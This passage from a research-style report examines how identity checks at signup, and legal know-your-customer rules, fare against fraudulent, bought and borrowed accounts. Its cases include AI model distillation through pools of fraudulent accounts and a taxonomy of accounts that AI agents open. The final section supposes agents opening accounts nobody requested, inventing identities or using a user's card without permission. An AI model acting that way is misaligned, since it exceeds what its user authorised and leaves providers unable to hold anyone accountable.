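AI-generated faces passed at most of the ten operators that estimate age from a selfie. The four operators that accepted a fake document had asked only for the front, and the researchers had sent them a crude image found online. All three operators that asked for both sides refused the AI-generated licence the researchers sent them. The two operators that also compared the document with a selfie refused the fakes as well. The numbers are small and the researchers deliberately made their forgeries easy to recognise, so the refusals are not evidence that a careful forgery would fail.

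The study can't be used to estimate a false acceptance rate, because for the selfie tests the researchers recorded whether any of the first three attempts succeeded. This shows a weakness but not how often an abuser could exploit it. They also tried few legitimate signups, so the email result suggests a broken check but doesn't measure its false refusal rate.

Some of these findings are relevant to cloud signup, because cloud providers can buy the same kinds of document and liveness software. An operator that accepts an obviously fake licence as evidence of age has not tested it for forgery. The SMS result also agrees with fraud research on temporary phone numbers.

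But an age check only has to establish that the visitor is an adult, and privacy rules discourage the operator from learning more. In Italy, the researchers think that matching a selfie to a document may not be lawful for an age check. An adult site loses visitors if the check is tedious and loses almost nothing when a teenager gets through, unless a regulator notices. A cloud provider can lose thousands of dollars to one bad customer, so it has more reason to pay for a strict check. Its abusers also have more money than a teenager and more to gain. The study doesn't measure the net effect of these differences.

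### Reading signed data instead of a picture

Most new passports contain a chip that stores the holder's name, date of birth and photo, along with a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone held against the passport can read the chip, and the vendor's software checks the signature with a key that the state has published. Changing a single letter of the name invalidates the signature. The software doesn't have to judge whether the document looks real, and AI image generators don't help a forger who lacks the state's private key. The chip also supplies a clean copy of the photo, which should remove many of the errors that DHS found in reading faces from pictures of documents.

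Some governments also issue identities that exist only on a phone. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes the international standard for mobile driving licences, which includes an online mode where the phone sets up the exchange and the service gets the holder's details directly from the issuing authority. This checks the document and the issuer's records in one step, so passing with a synthetic identity would require a corrupt or deceived official.

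A signature proves that the state issued the data in a document, but the provider must still verify that the document belongs to the person presenting it. The related standard for identity documents on mobile devices leaves this check to the provider, which needs a face match and a liveness check, or has to trust the phone's own lock. Stolen and borrowed identities therefore remain a problem. A signature also stays valid after the owner reports a passport stolen, so the provider can't detect the cancellation unless it can consult a list of cancelled documents.

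The other difficulty is that many people lack a suitable document. Only about half of Americans have a passport, ordinary US driving licences have no readable chip, and only some states issue mobile licences. EU countries have put chips in new identity cards since 2021, but older cards remain in use. Each EU country must also offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identity document.

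If 40% of the hypothetical service's honest applicants had no chip they could scan, requiring a chip scan would exclude 392,000 of them. If the provider let those applicants send a photograph instead, fraudsters could do the same, and the check would stop only those its image software could detect.

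## Accounts bought, rented or stolen after the checks are passed

Every signup check tests an applicant once, before the account exists. A cloud provider that reads the chip in a passport and matches the photo to the applicant's face can be fairly sure who is applying, but it learns nothing about who will use the account a week later. Anyone with the login details can use it, including a buyer, a thief or an AI agent that picks up an account another agent left behind.

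Someone who never faced the identity check can get an account in three main ways. Merchants open accounts to sell them. Real people pass the check and then let someone else use the account, usually for money. Thieves take over ordinary customers' accounts.

People who sell accounts have to pass the check for each one, so phone codes, cards and document checks all push up their prices. None of these checks stops people who rent out their own accounts, because the details they give are true. A provider can limit how many accounts one person holds, and people who have shown a passport may worry that investigators will trace them if they rent out an account. Signup checks don't stop theft either, because the thief takes over an account that someone else opened. At most, they give the provider a phone number or photo that it can use later to test whether the person logging in is the customer.

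### The trade in ready-made accounts

In their Twitter study, Thomas and colleagues ordered accounts from merchants every two weeks in 2012 and 2013, usually 1,000 at a time. Accounts cost one to 20 cents each, with a median of four, and MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120,000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013) gives the total cost as just over $5,000. Merchants filled 70% of the orders within a day. Individual merchants' prices hardly changed in ten months, which the researchers attributed to a lack of pressure on the trade.

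Email confirmation added to the price of Twitter accounts, which averaged $47 per thousand with a confirmed address and $30 without one. The merchants usually confirmed accounts with Hotmail addresses, which sold for 0.4 to 3 cents each, so Hotmail's weak signup check made Twitter's email check cheap to pass.

Merchants also kept accounts in stock. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's were nearly a year old. Age was a selling point because services want stronger evidence before disabling an established account. Twitter mainly looked for abusive behaviour, such as posting spam links, which idle accounts don't show. It eventually caught 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed idle.

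Twitter's mass suspension destroyed that stock. "All of the stock got suspended", one merchant complained to the researchers. Just after the suspensions, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended on delivery, but two weeks later the share had fallen to 54% because the merchants had made new accounts. At the median price, and ignoring free replacements, a working account cost about 4 cents before the suspensions, 40 cents just after them, and 9 cents two weeks later. The merchants had little to lose by carrying on, and Thomas and colleagues estimated that all 27 together earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year.

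The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, but many of the same merchants advertised phone-verified Google accounts for 3 to 50 cents. *Exploring the Insecurity of Google Account Registration Protocol via Model Checking* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported prices of up to $4.50. On one site, accounts verified with American numbers cost eight times as much as the rest, so the phone number probably accounted for much of the price. Google had introduced defences that broke some account-creation tools from 2017, but people could still buy its accounts in bulk. Those defences may explain why the highest price in 2019 was nine times the highest in 2013, though advertisements on a few sites are weak evidence of a trend.

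### Storm-1152

Microsoft took to court a group in Vietnam that it calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. It also sold tools for passing CAPTCHAs at other companies, and it operated openly, with training videos and customer support. One customer was Octo Tempest, also known as Scattered Spider, a criminal group that breaks into companies and extorts them. Microsoft says Storm-1152 earned "millions of dollars". A total of $7.5 million would average one cent per account.

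Accounts this cheap can do a lot of harm at other companies. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes a major customer whose systems suffered outages in March 2023, when a flood of fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts signed up for its free trials. The customer then blocked all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses, so the failure of Microsoft's signup checks also shut out every honest applicant who used one.

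On 7 December 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft to seize Storm-1152's American infrastructure and take its websites offline. Signup traffic at Microsoft immediately fell by about 60%, close to the share of signups that the company or its partners later identified as abusive. If both figures are right, most signups were fraudulent and Storm-1152 was behind most of those. Akamai put the fraudulent share of account creation across its customers at 8.3%.

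How long the improvement lasted is unclear. A Microsoft lawyer said the group's activity fell to "almost zero for quite some time". Arkose Labs, which supplies Microsoft's CAPTCHA and helped with the case, saw the group rebuilding by late January 2024. Customers could reach its new site only from Vietnam or through a connection that appeared to come from there, so the lawsuit had at least made buying harder. Microsoft seized that site in July. Neither company gives prices from before and after each seizure, which would show how much the lawsuits cost abusers. In the year from April 2024, Microsoft was still blocking about 1.6 million bot signup attempts an hour.

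### Cloud accounts and verified accounts on offer in 2026

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of account sellers published in August by a company that sells data on internet domains, found many kinds of accounts for sale besides webmail. One site advertised accounts at Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, for $30, $45 and $70, and claimed to have sold more than 2,567 of them. Another offered TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name identity check, at about $3.20 each. Others listed accounts for AI services, including ChatGPT and Grok, and verified merchant accounts at Stripe.

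DomainTools relied on what the sites claimed, so some of these sellers may deliver nothing. It also doesn't establish where the cloud accounts came from. It notes that older accounts still cost more (one site charged $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one), and it believes that many established accounts on sale were stolen from their owners.

If the cloud prices are real, they are high enough to matter to some abusers. Someone mining cryptocurrency on free trials, at two cents per account, couldn't pay $30. That price would have been negligible to Parks, who took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers. The verified TikTok accounts are more worrying for document checks because they sell for about a fifth of the $15 that a forged image of an identity document cost in 2024. For some services, buying an account that has passed an identity check may be cheaper than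 trying to cheat the check.

### Identities borrowed from real people

North Korea has placed thousands of skilled IT workers in remote jobs under other people's names, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*. Employers and job platforms have more reason than most websites to check identities, but the workers pass their checks by using Americans' real details and helpers inside the United States.

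The Justice Department indicted one helper, Christina Chapman, on charges that between October 2020 and October 2023 she helped overseas workers validate stolen identities and ran a "laptop farm", keeping employer-issued computers in her homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country. The IRS counts 68 stolen identities and 309 defrauded American businesses. The scheme was worth $17 million, or about $55,000 per business, which leaves plenty of money to pay for a helper and a false name.

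Someone who lends their identity is part of the arrangement, so they are less likely to complain than the victim of a stolen identity. In a case announced by the Justice Department, an affidavit says that the chief executive of an American company held a video call in March 2023 with a job applicant named Vong and checked his US passport and Maryland driving licence. Another man, a software developer from North Korea, had attended an earlier interview and later attended the work meetings. The check correctly identified Vong, so more accurate document or face-matching software would not have helped.

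Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities. He managed as many as 871 of them and helped operate at least three laptop farms, according to the Justice Department. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 accounts at job platforms, money transmitters, email services and social networks, or about three for each identity, and was sentenced to five years in prison. His customers used the identities to get jobs at 40 American companies. The Justice Department describes the identities as "stolen or borrowed" but doesn't say how many were stolen, so the case doesn't show how often people lend their names willingly.

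Some people lend an account without understanding what they are agreeing to. *Poultry Markets*, a 2012 study of businesses that sold Twitter followers, found that customers handed over their passwords because the services looked legitimate. It identified 1,577 customers of two such services and 1,041 spam messages sent through customers' accounts. These customers had opened their accounts honestly, often long before sharing their passwords.

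### Pools of accounts used to copy AI models

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it without permission, which requires a very large number of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic competes with all three, and its attributions rest on its own records and, in some cases, on corroboration from unnamed industry partners.

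Anthropic says the developers used proxy services, which resell access to AI models through accounts they control. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A developer that buys access this way never signs up with Anthropic, so a signup check can examine only the reseller. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. A provider that inspected the shell company's papers might find a properly registered business.

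That report, published in September, also gives enough detail to estimate how heavily each pool of accounts was used. Most of the counts are rounded, and the accounts may also have carried other traffic.

| Developer | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | busiest day | 3,500 | 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu | ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 |
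| Xiaomi | 20 days | 1,500 | 400,000 | about 13 |
| Moonshot | ten days | 5,380 | 300,000 | about 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out unless it belongs to a business. Six requests a day is ordinary use for one person, so each of Moonshot's accounts would have looked normal on its own. Spreading requests this thinly takes thousands of accounts, which is affordable only if accounts are cheap.

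Alibaba could also afford spare accounts. When Anthropic banned its pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which were paid for with virtual cards, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic doesn't say what the accounts cost, but even at the $30 one seller asked for an Amazon cloud account, 5,000 would cost $150,000, which is very little for a company that trains large AI models.

Better signup checks could still make these pools harder to fill. In February Anthropic said that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification there.

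### Checking again after signup

A provider can repeat a check after the account is open. Only 47% of the accounts in the Twitter study came with the password to the linked email address, so a second confirmation email would have locked out the buyers of the other 53%. Thomas and colleagues expected merchants to adapt by including the email login, but the merchants would then lose the income from reselling the addresses at a 20% discount. A second phone code has a similar effect on accounts verified with rented numbers.

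Repeating an identity check can lock out more honest customers. Anthropic asks for proof of identity only when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. It gives no figures for how many customers it asks or how many of those it bans are honest. At the error rate of the best vendor in the US government's study, asking every honest customer of the hypothetical service to repeat such a check could lock out about 103,000 of them. Asking only the 1% whose behaviour looked suspicious could lock out about 1,000. Both figures are probably too high, because these customers have already passed once. A willing lender can also pass again, but has to be available each time and may want more money.

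Device binding ties an account to a particular phone or computer, so the provider notices logins from any other. This should catch many people who steal or buy accounts. It is much weaker against borrowed identities, because in a laptop farm the worker abroad controls the employer's own computer, which really is at an American address. It also works poorly for cloud computing, because customers' programs connect from many machines using API keys, which work like passwords. Anthropic describes intruders who stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

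Monitoring can work well when many accounts share an origin. Thomas and colleagues built a program that examined how accounts had been registered, including patterns in their names and how fast the signup form was filled in. It recognised 95% of the accounts they had bought, including idle ones. When Twitter suspended the matching accounts, the owners of only 0.08% asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. Some honest owners may have given up without asking. The researchers warned that the program was suitable only for past registrations, because merchants would change their methods if Twitter used it on new ones.

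DomainTools recommends watching for accounts that sit idle for months and then suddenly send requests in bulk, and asking established customers for further proof when their region, device and recovery email all change together. It reports no test of either rule, and the second will sometimes flag an honest customer who has moved abroad and bought a new phone.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, rather than banning them one at a time. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. This approach needs several accounts to compare, so it doesn't help against a person who rents one account and uses it moderately. In Vong's case, the plainest sign of deception was that the man in the meetings had a different face from the man in the passport.

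## What legal requirements to identify customers have achieved

Companies chose most of the checks described so far, and could relax them when the checks drove away too many customers. But governments require phone companies, domain name registries, some hosting firms and almost all banks to establish who a customer is before serving them, under what are called know-your-customer rules. Each rule takes effect on a known date, so comparing abuse before and after that date can serve as a natural experiment. However, few governments had a good count from before, and most changed something else at the same time.

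### Registering SIM cards

By January 2021, 157 countries required people to register their SIM cards, according to GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. The theory is that scammers will stop sending fraudulent texts once the police can find out who holds a number. A working register would also make phone verification at signup more informative, because each number would be linked to a name.

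The Philippines passed its SIM registration law in October 2022. The Senate of the Philippines (2023) listed terrorism, text scams, bank fraud and "massive disinformation" among the crimes that registration should deter. Phone companies had to sell SIM cards deactivated and could activate them only after the buyers had registered. Existing customers had to supply a photo and personal details by 25 July 2023 or risk losing service, according to The Star's *Loophole in SIM card law* (2023).

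While SIM registration was still open in the Philippines, a government spokesperson predicted that text scams would be "drastically reduced", according to PTV News' *DICT sees decline in text scams with SIM registration law*. By then, 45.8 million SIM cards had been registered, 27% of the total, which implies about 169 million in all. By September 2023 the register held more than 118 million, according to TRT World's *'Monkey' ID photo mocks Philippines' new SIM card registration law* (2023). About 50 million cards, or three in ten, were missing from it. Some must have been spares, and others may have belonged to scammers or to people without a suitable document, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

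To test the system, investigators from the National Bureau of Investigation then registered a SIM card using an identity card with a picture of a monkey on it. Nothing in the process on this occasion compared the photo with a person or with official records, though one attempt isn't enough to estimate a false acceptance rate.

The telecom regulator acknowledged in June 2024 that scams had continued, but defended the SIM registration law as an important tool, according to *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams, says NTC* (2024). Scam calls then rose from 108,157 in the first quarter of 2024 to 351,699 in the first quarter of 2025, according to ABS-CBN's *DICT to work with telcos to improve SIM registration law*. Both quarters came after the law took effect, so the rise doesn't show whether the law reduced scam calls. The count also grows when more people report them.

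Enforcement of SIM registration in the Philippines was weak, and people began selling registered cards. A government cybercrime agency received reports that unregistered cards still worked and that scammers were using them, according to ABS-CBN's *Text scams continue despite SIM registration, DICT admits*. Police arrested 608 people for cybercrime between December 2024 and June 2025, some of them for selling cards already registered in another name, according to The Star's *Watchdog renews push to limit SIM registration in Philippines to fight scams* (2025). In *SIM registration law failed to curb scams*, Mateo (2024) quotes campaigners for repeal as saying that the law "actually strengthens scammers". The arrests support a narrower claim, that sellers of registered cards found buyers. Requiring people to register in person would make this trade harder, but Senator Win Gatchalian has called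 such proposals inconvenient for consumers, according to IMT News' *Gatchalian calls for probe into ongoing text scams despite SIM registration law*.

Mexico opened a register of mobile phone users in 2009, largely to trace extortion calls, and abandoned it within about three years. GSMA reported that extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010. Drug violence was rising in those years, so the register probably caused neither increase. But it evidently didn't bring extortion down. Congress approved a second register with biometric data in 2021, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2022. A third began in January 2026.

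The GSMA looked for evidence across countries in 2013 and again in 2016, and found no empirical proof that SIM registration reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, which gives it a reason to be sceptical, and the lack of studies does not prove that registration has no effect. British officials who examined the idea after the 2005 London bombings also concluded that it would not significantly help investigators. However, strict SIM rules may partly explain why phone codes cost most in Japan and Australia.

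### China's paperwork for domain names

Domain names provide better evidence, because security organisations publish blacklists of the names that spammers and fraudsters use. A registry runs one ending, such as .dk for Denmark, and companies called registrars sell names to the public. Buying a name resembles opening a cloud account because the seller doesn't know the applicant, the purchase takes minutes, and abusers want many of them cheaply.

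For much of 2007 and 2008, China's registry sold .cn names for one yuan, about 12 to 15 US cents, and asked for little documentation. Spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 the registry began requiring paperwork, including company credentials and a stamped seal, according to Spamhaus (2009), an organisation that tracks spam. The new policy also barred individuals from registering .cn names, according to Krebs on Security (2010). The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

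Liu, Levchenko and colleagues measured the result in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, using three spam feeds, a blacklist, and the registration dates of 1,000 spam domains. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. For about six weeks they kept advertising .cn names they had already bought, then switched to Russia's .ru, where new spam registrations climbed to the level previously seen in China. The total volume of spam didn't change.

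The study can't separate the effect of the paperwork from the effect of the price, because the minimum cost of a thousand domain names rose from about $150 to about $10,000 on the same day. Much of the drop also came before the registry announced the policy, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some spammers may have had inside knowledge.

Russia planned a similar identity rule for 1 April 2010, and Krebs on Security expected the spammers to move on again. Many seem to have stayed, since one third of the different domains that the security company M86 found in spam that August still ended in .ru, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

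China's improvement did not last. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), a technical report for the European Commission, counted 177,374 .cn names on spam blacklists in the second quarter of 2021, more than for any ending except .com. That was about 170 of every 10,000 .cn names. China had allowed individuals to register names again from 2012, but it still required proof of identity.

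### Denmark's before and after

Denmark is the clearest case because its registry counted abuse before and after the change. According to DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, the registry had since March 2015 compared Danish applicants' details with the national registers of people and companies, and posted a letter to every new domain holder. In November 2017 a consultant working for DIFO still found 3,075 web shops that looked like scams, mostly shops that appear normal and sell counterfeit goods. Checking details against a register doesn't stop a fraudster who uses a real Dane's details.

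*Increase trust* (DIFO, 2018) describes two changes that DIFO then made. Danish customers had to log in with NemID, the national digital identity, so knowing somebody's name and address was no longer enough. Foreign customers received a risk score. Those who raised no concern got their domain at once, low-risk ones got it but had to document their identity within 30 days, and high-risk ones had to send documents before the domain would work.

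| When | Suspected scam shops | Share of .dk web shops |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 3,075 | 6.73% |
| End of March 2018 | 475 | 1.03% |
| Later, after tighter checks on foreign customers | about 50 | 0.12% |

The first two rows come from DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* and the last from its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*. The total number of web shops implied by each row stays between 42,000 and 46,000, so growth in honest shops doesn't explain the fall in the share.

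Neither other changes at the time nor weaknesses in the counts look large enough to explain a fall of more than 98%. Police and prosecutors were seizing .dk names through the courts, and had taken 700 in 2016 alone. According to DIFO's *DK Hostmaster makes online fraud more difficult*, the registry also simplified registration and dropped its letter-based check for foreigners, changes that if anything should have made abuse easier. DIFO commissioned the counts and had an interest in the result, and the consultant identified suspected scams, not proven ones.

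By June 2018 the registry had removed 3,816 names for lack of documentation. In a footnote to one of its counts, it mentions four customers whose documents it rejected. Most of the others seem not to have answered, so the check worked mainly because customers didn't reply, and hardly at all because the registry recognised forgeries. Asking for documents works against scam shops because their owners can buy another domain elsewhere for a few dollars instead of replying. Someone who stands to take $3.5 million of computing, as Parks did, has much more reason to reply.

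The 3,816 removals exceed the drop of 2,600 in suspected shops between the first two counts. The periods don't match exactly, but some of the extra names may have belonged to honest owners who missed an email. DIFO doesn't report how many.

The improvement lasted. Bayer and colleagues found 168 .dk names on their blacklists in the second quarter of 2021 and judged that abusers had registered only 15 of them and hacked the rest. The true number registered by abusers is probably somewhat higher, because .dk records don't name the registrar, so the researchers couldn't spot bulk purchases. They suggest that the price of $9 to $10 may also have deterred abusers, but it hadn't stopped thousands of scam shops from paying for Danish names before 2017. In 2025 the registry, now called Punktum dk, contacted 953 holders about misuse of their domains, out of about 1.3 million .dk names.

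None of these figures shows whether the scam shops closed or moved to another domain ending. DIFO acknowledges in its presentation that a registry can take away a domain name but can't stop the production of counterfeit goods. Belgium's registry has since adopted a similar check, which requires flagged applicants to prove their identity before their domain names work. JD Supra's *DNS Belgium leverages AI with RegCheck tool* reports that malicious registrations fell by 30% in the first seven months compared with the same months a year earlier.

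### Comparing registrars

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared how 31 registrars sold domain names under 165 endings, to find which practices were associated with more phishing. The study used 14,474 domains that criminals had registered for phishing and that appeared on blacklists between August 2023 and January 2024. The table gives the change in phishing associated with each practice when the statistical model holds the others constant.

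| Practice | Change in the number of phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Software can open accounts or register names | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone confirmed before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% |

The 63% overstates how well restrictions separate abusers from honest customers. The model counts phishing domains without adjusting for how many legitimate ones each registrar sells, and a registry that admits only local residents or members of a profession will have fewer customers, both honest and fraudulent. So the researchers also compared the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. In that comparison, restrictions lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by about 19%. At the hypothetical service where 2% of signups are fraudulent,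 the same reduction would lower that share to about 1.6%.

The result for email and phone confirmation is also hard to take at face value, because confirmed email accounts cost abusers pennies and only six of the 31 registrars confirmed that a phone number worked. Registrars that confirm contact details may also be more careful in general. The researchers present all these figures as associations.

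They also expect that if every registry checked identities, abusers would adapt by stealing identities or breaking into legitimate websites. Bayer and colleagues had already classified 42% of the abused domain names under European country endings as hacked sites, though they attribute this to how many people use those endings, not to stricter checks.

The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, will test that prediction. It requires registries and registrars to keep accurate data about domain holders and to verify at least one means of contact, a weaker requirement than Denmark's. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but a month later the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not having finished. A before-and-after comparison therefore has no single starting date.

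### Hosting companies in India and China

India's rule is the closest precedent for customer identification at cloud providers. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, ordered data centres, cloud providers, and companies that rent out virtual servers or run virtual private networks (VPNs, which hide a user's network address) to record customers' validated names, addresses and phone numbers. They also had to record the network addresses they assigned and each customer's reason for hiring the service, and keep all these records for at least five years after the customer left.

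ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India within about two months rather than comply. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian network addresses from servers in Singapore and Britain, so its customers lost very little and the Indian government obtained no customer names. CERT-In postponed the deadline for customer records from June to September 2022. The large cloud companies, which have data centres and business customers in India, stayed.

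How the firms reacted is much clearer than what happened to abuse. CERT-In recorded about 1.4 million security incidents in 2022 and about 2 million in 2024. But the same order required organisations to report incidents within six hours, so reports would probably have risen even if attacks had stayed level.

China's rule is broader and older. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, bars companies that provide network access, domain registration, phone service or online publishing from serving anyone who doesn't give their real identity, and is enforced mainly through fines. Phone companies have also had to scan new customers' faces since December 2019. A market in registered identities followed in China too. In October 2020 the government began a national campaign against people who sell their registered phone and bank cards to fraudsters, but identity-verified TikTok accounts were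 still on sale in 2026.

### The American proposal for cloud providers

The United States does not require cloud providers to identify their customers, but it came close to doing so. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). In October 2023 President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers and to the training of large AI models. The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024.

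The Commerce Department's proposed rule covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers run software they choose, and foreign firms that resell those services. The category included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. It also included "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", as Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes, so providers would have had to check the identity of customers who paid nothing.

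The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required each provider to have a written customer identification programme, setting out how it collects identifying information about its customers and how it verifies the identity of foreign ones. The rule defined the customer as whoever contracts to create or maintain the account, which matters when software does the signing up. The department could also have barred certain foreign persons, or people in certain countries, from American cloud services, and providers would have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential for use in cyberattacks, according to the law firm Blank Rome.

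The rule required only foreigners to prove their identity, so it depended on telling them from Americans. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that providers would therefore have to demand documents from Americans too. Providers could instead accept an applicant's word, or an American card and address, but that would let through the foreigners with the most to hide. The North Korean workers who used Americans' identities, for example, could have supplied either.

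In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT also objected to what providers would have to keep and hand over. Providers would record each foreign user's name, address, email, phone number, card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the network address and time of every login. CDT thought this might conflict with European data protection law. It also argued that the reports on AI training would force providers to disclose customer details that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, protects unless the government has a subpoena or other legal process. It urged the department to drop the forced disclosures and limit what providers collect and how long they keep it.

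The proposal would also have led providers to turn away some honest foreigners. Suppose half of the hypothetical service's 980,000 honest applicants were foreign, and the service used the best document vendor in the US government's study to check them. That vendor refused 10.5% of genuine people, so the service would turn away about 51,000. Providers could have lowered that number by using other verification methods, since the proposal let them tailor their programmes.

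The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and would profit from the rule, still describes the final version as forthcoming. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training, but left in place his own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks.

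In November 2026 the same bureau of the Commerce Department issued a rule about rented computing, but it is an export control and doesn't complete the 2024 proposal. It addresses companies that couldn't legally buy advanced AI chips in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they had been renting time on such chips in other countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country.

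Twelve million units is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than any free trial offers. The rule also places the duty mainly on the hardware supplier, who must ask what the data centre knows about its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This gives large data centres a strong reason to know their biggest customers but changes nothing for small accounts.

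### What stands behind a bank's checks

Lawyers explaining the 2024 proposal compared it with the rules for banks. Since 2003 an American bank has had to collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the person's identity within a reasonable time. The rules differ after the account opens, because banks must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Banks, casinos, money transmitters and other financial firms with the same duty filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Government examiners inspect banks regularly, and penalties can be very large. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

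That case also shows that identifying customers isn't enough to stop criminals from using a bank. One criminal network moved more than $470 million through TD Bank, partly by giving employees gift cards. For years, the bank's automated monitoring had excluded most transactions, so the failure was mainly in what happened after the accounts were opened.

Estimates of how much these rules reduce crime are low and unreliable. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime calculated in 2011 that governments probably seize about 0.2% of the money that criminals launder. Both the amount seized and the amount laundered are uncertain, and the ratio leaves out criminals who avoided banks because they expected questions. The rules do give investigators a name and a record of payments to start from. A cloud provider that accepts any working card may not have that information.

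The most direct test of such a duty involved company formation agents, which set up companies for clients and fall under the same international standards. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted an untraceable company and sent more than 7,000 emails to agents in 182 countries. Of the agents who replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for no identity documents at all. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in the United States and Britain. Reminding agents of the rules or penalties made no difference, but far fewer asked for certified documents when the supposed client offered extra money.

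## Three kinds of account that an AI agent opens

A duty to identify customers rests on the assumption that a person wants the account. Accounts opened by AI agents fall into three kinds, depending on whether that person exists and can be identified. A delegated account is one an agent opens at the request of a person the provider can identify. A concealed account is one an agent opens for a person who hides behind false or borrowed details. A self-opened account is one an agent opens without anyone asking for it.

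Concealed accounts are the familiar kind. Most of the fraud described so far involved people who wanted accounts under other names and used hired workers or simple scripts to get them. An agent can replace the worker or the script, but the person's goal is the same. Delegated and self-opened accounts are newer, and most of the evidence about them dates from 2026.

| Kind | Who asked for the account | Details on the form | Whom the provider can pursue |
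|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | the agent's user | the user's own | the user |
| Concealed | a person in hiding | invented, or somebody else's | nobody, or the wrong person |
| Self-opened | nobody | invented, or those of the person the agent works for | nobody, or a person who didn't know |

The provider sees only the details on the form, which don't show who asked for the account. An agent that uses its user's name and card without permission submits the same form as one that followed instructions. An agent that invents a name for its own purposes looks like one that a fraudster sent. Even a perfect document check would show only that the named person exists and took part.

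### Hard cases

Suppose a user tells an agent to "get this online," and the agent opens a hosting account in the user's name with a card the user has given it. The user never mentioned an account, but a website needs a host, so the request covers it. A reasonable test is whether the account is an ordinary means to what the user asked for. This one is, so it is delegated. If the agent doesn't have the user's details and makes some up, the provider can't identify anyone, even though the user isn't trying to hide. That account is closer to self-opened, because nobody asked for hosting under a made-up name.

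An agent can also make mistakes inside a delegated account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* quotes a reader who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent picked superseal.cc. The user could fairly complain, but the account is still delegated because they asked for a domain.

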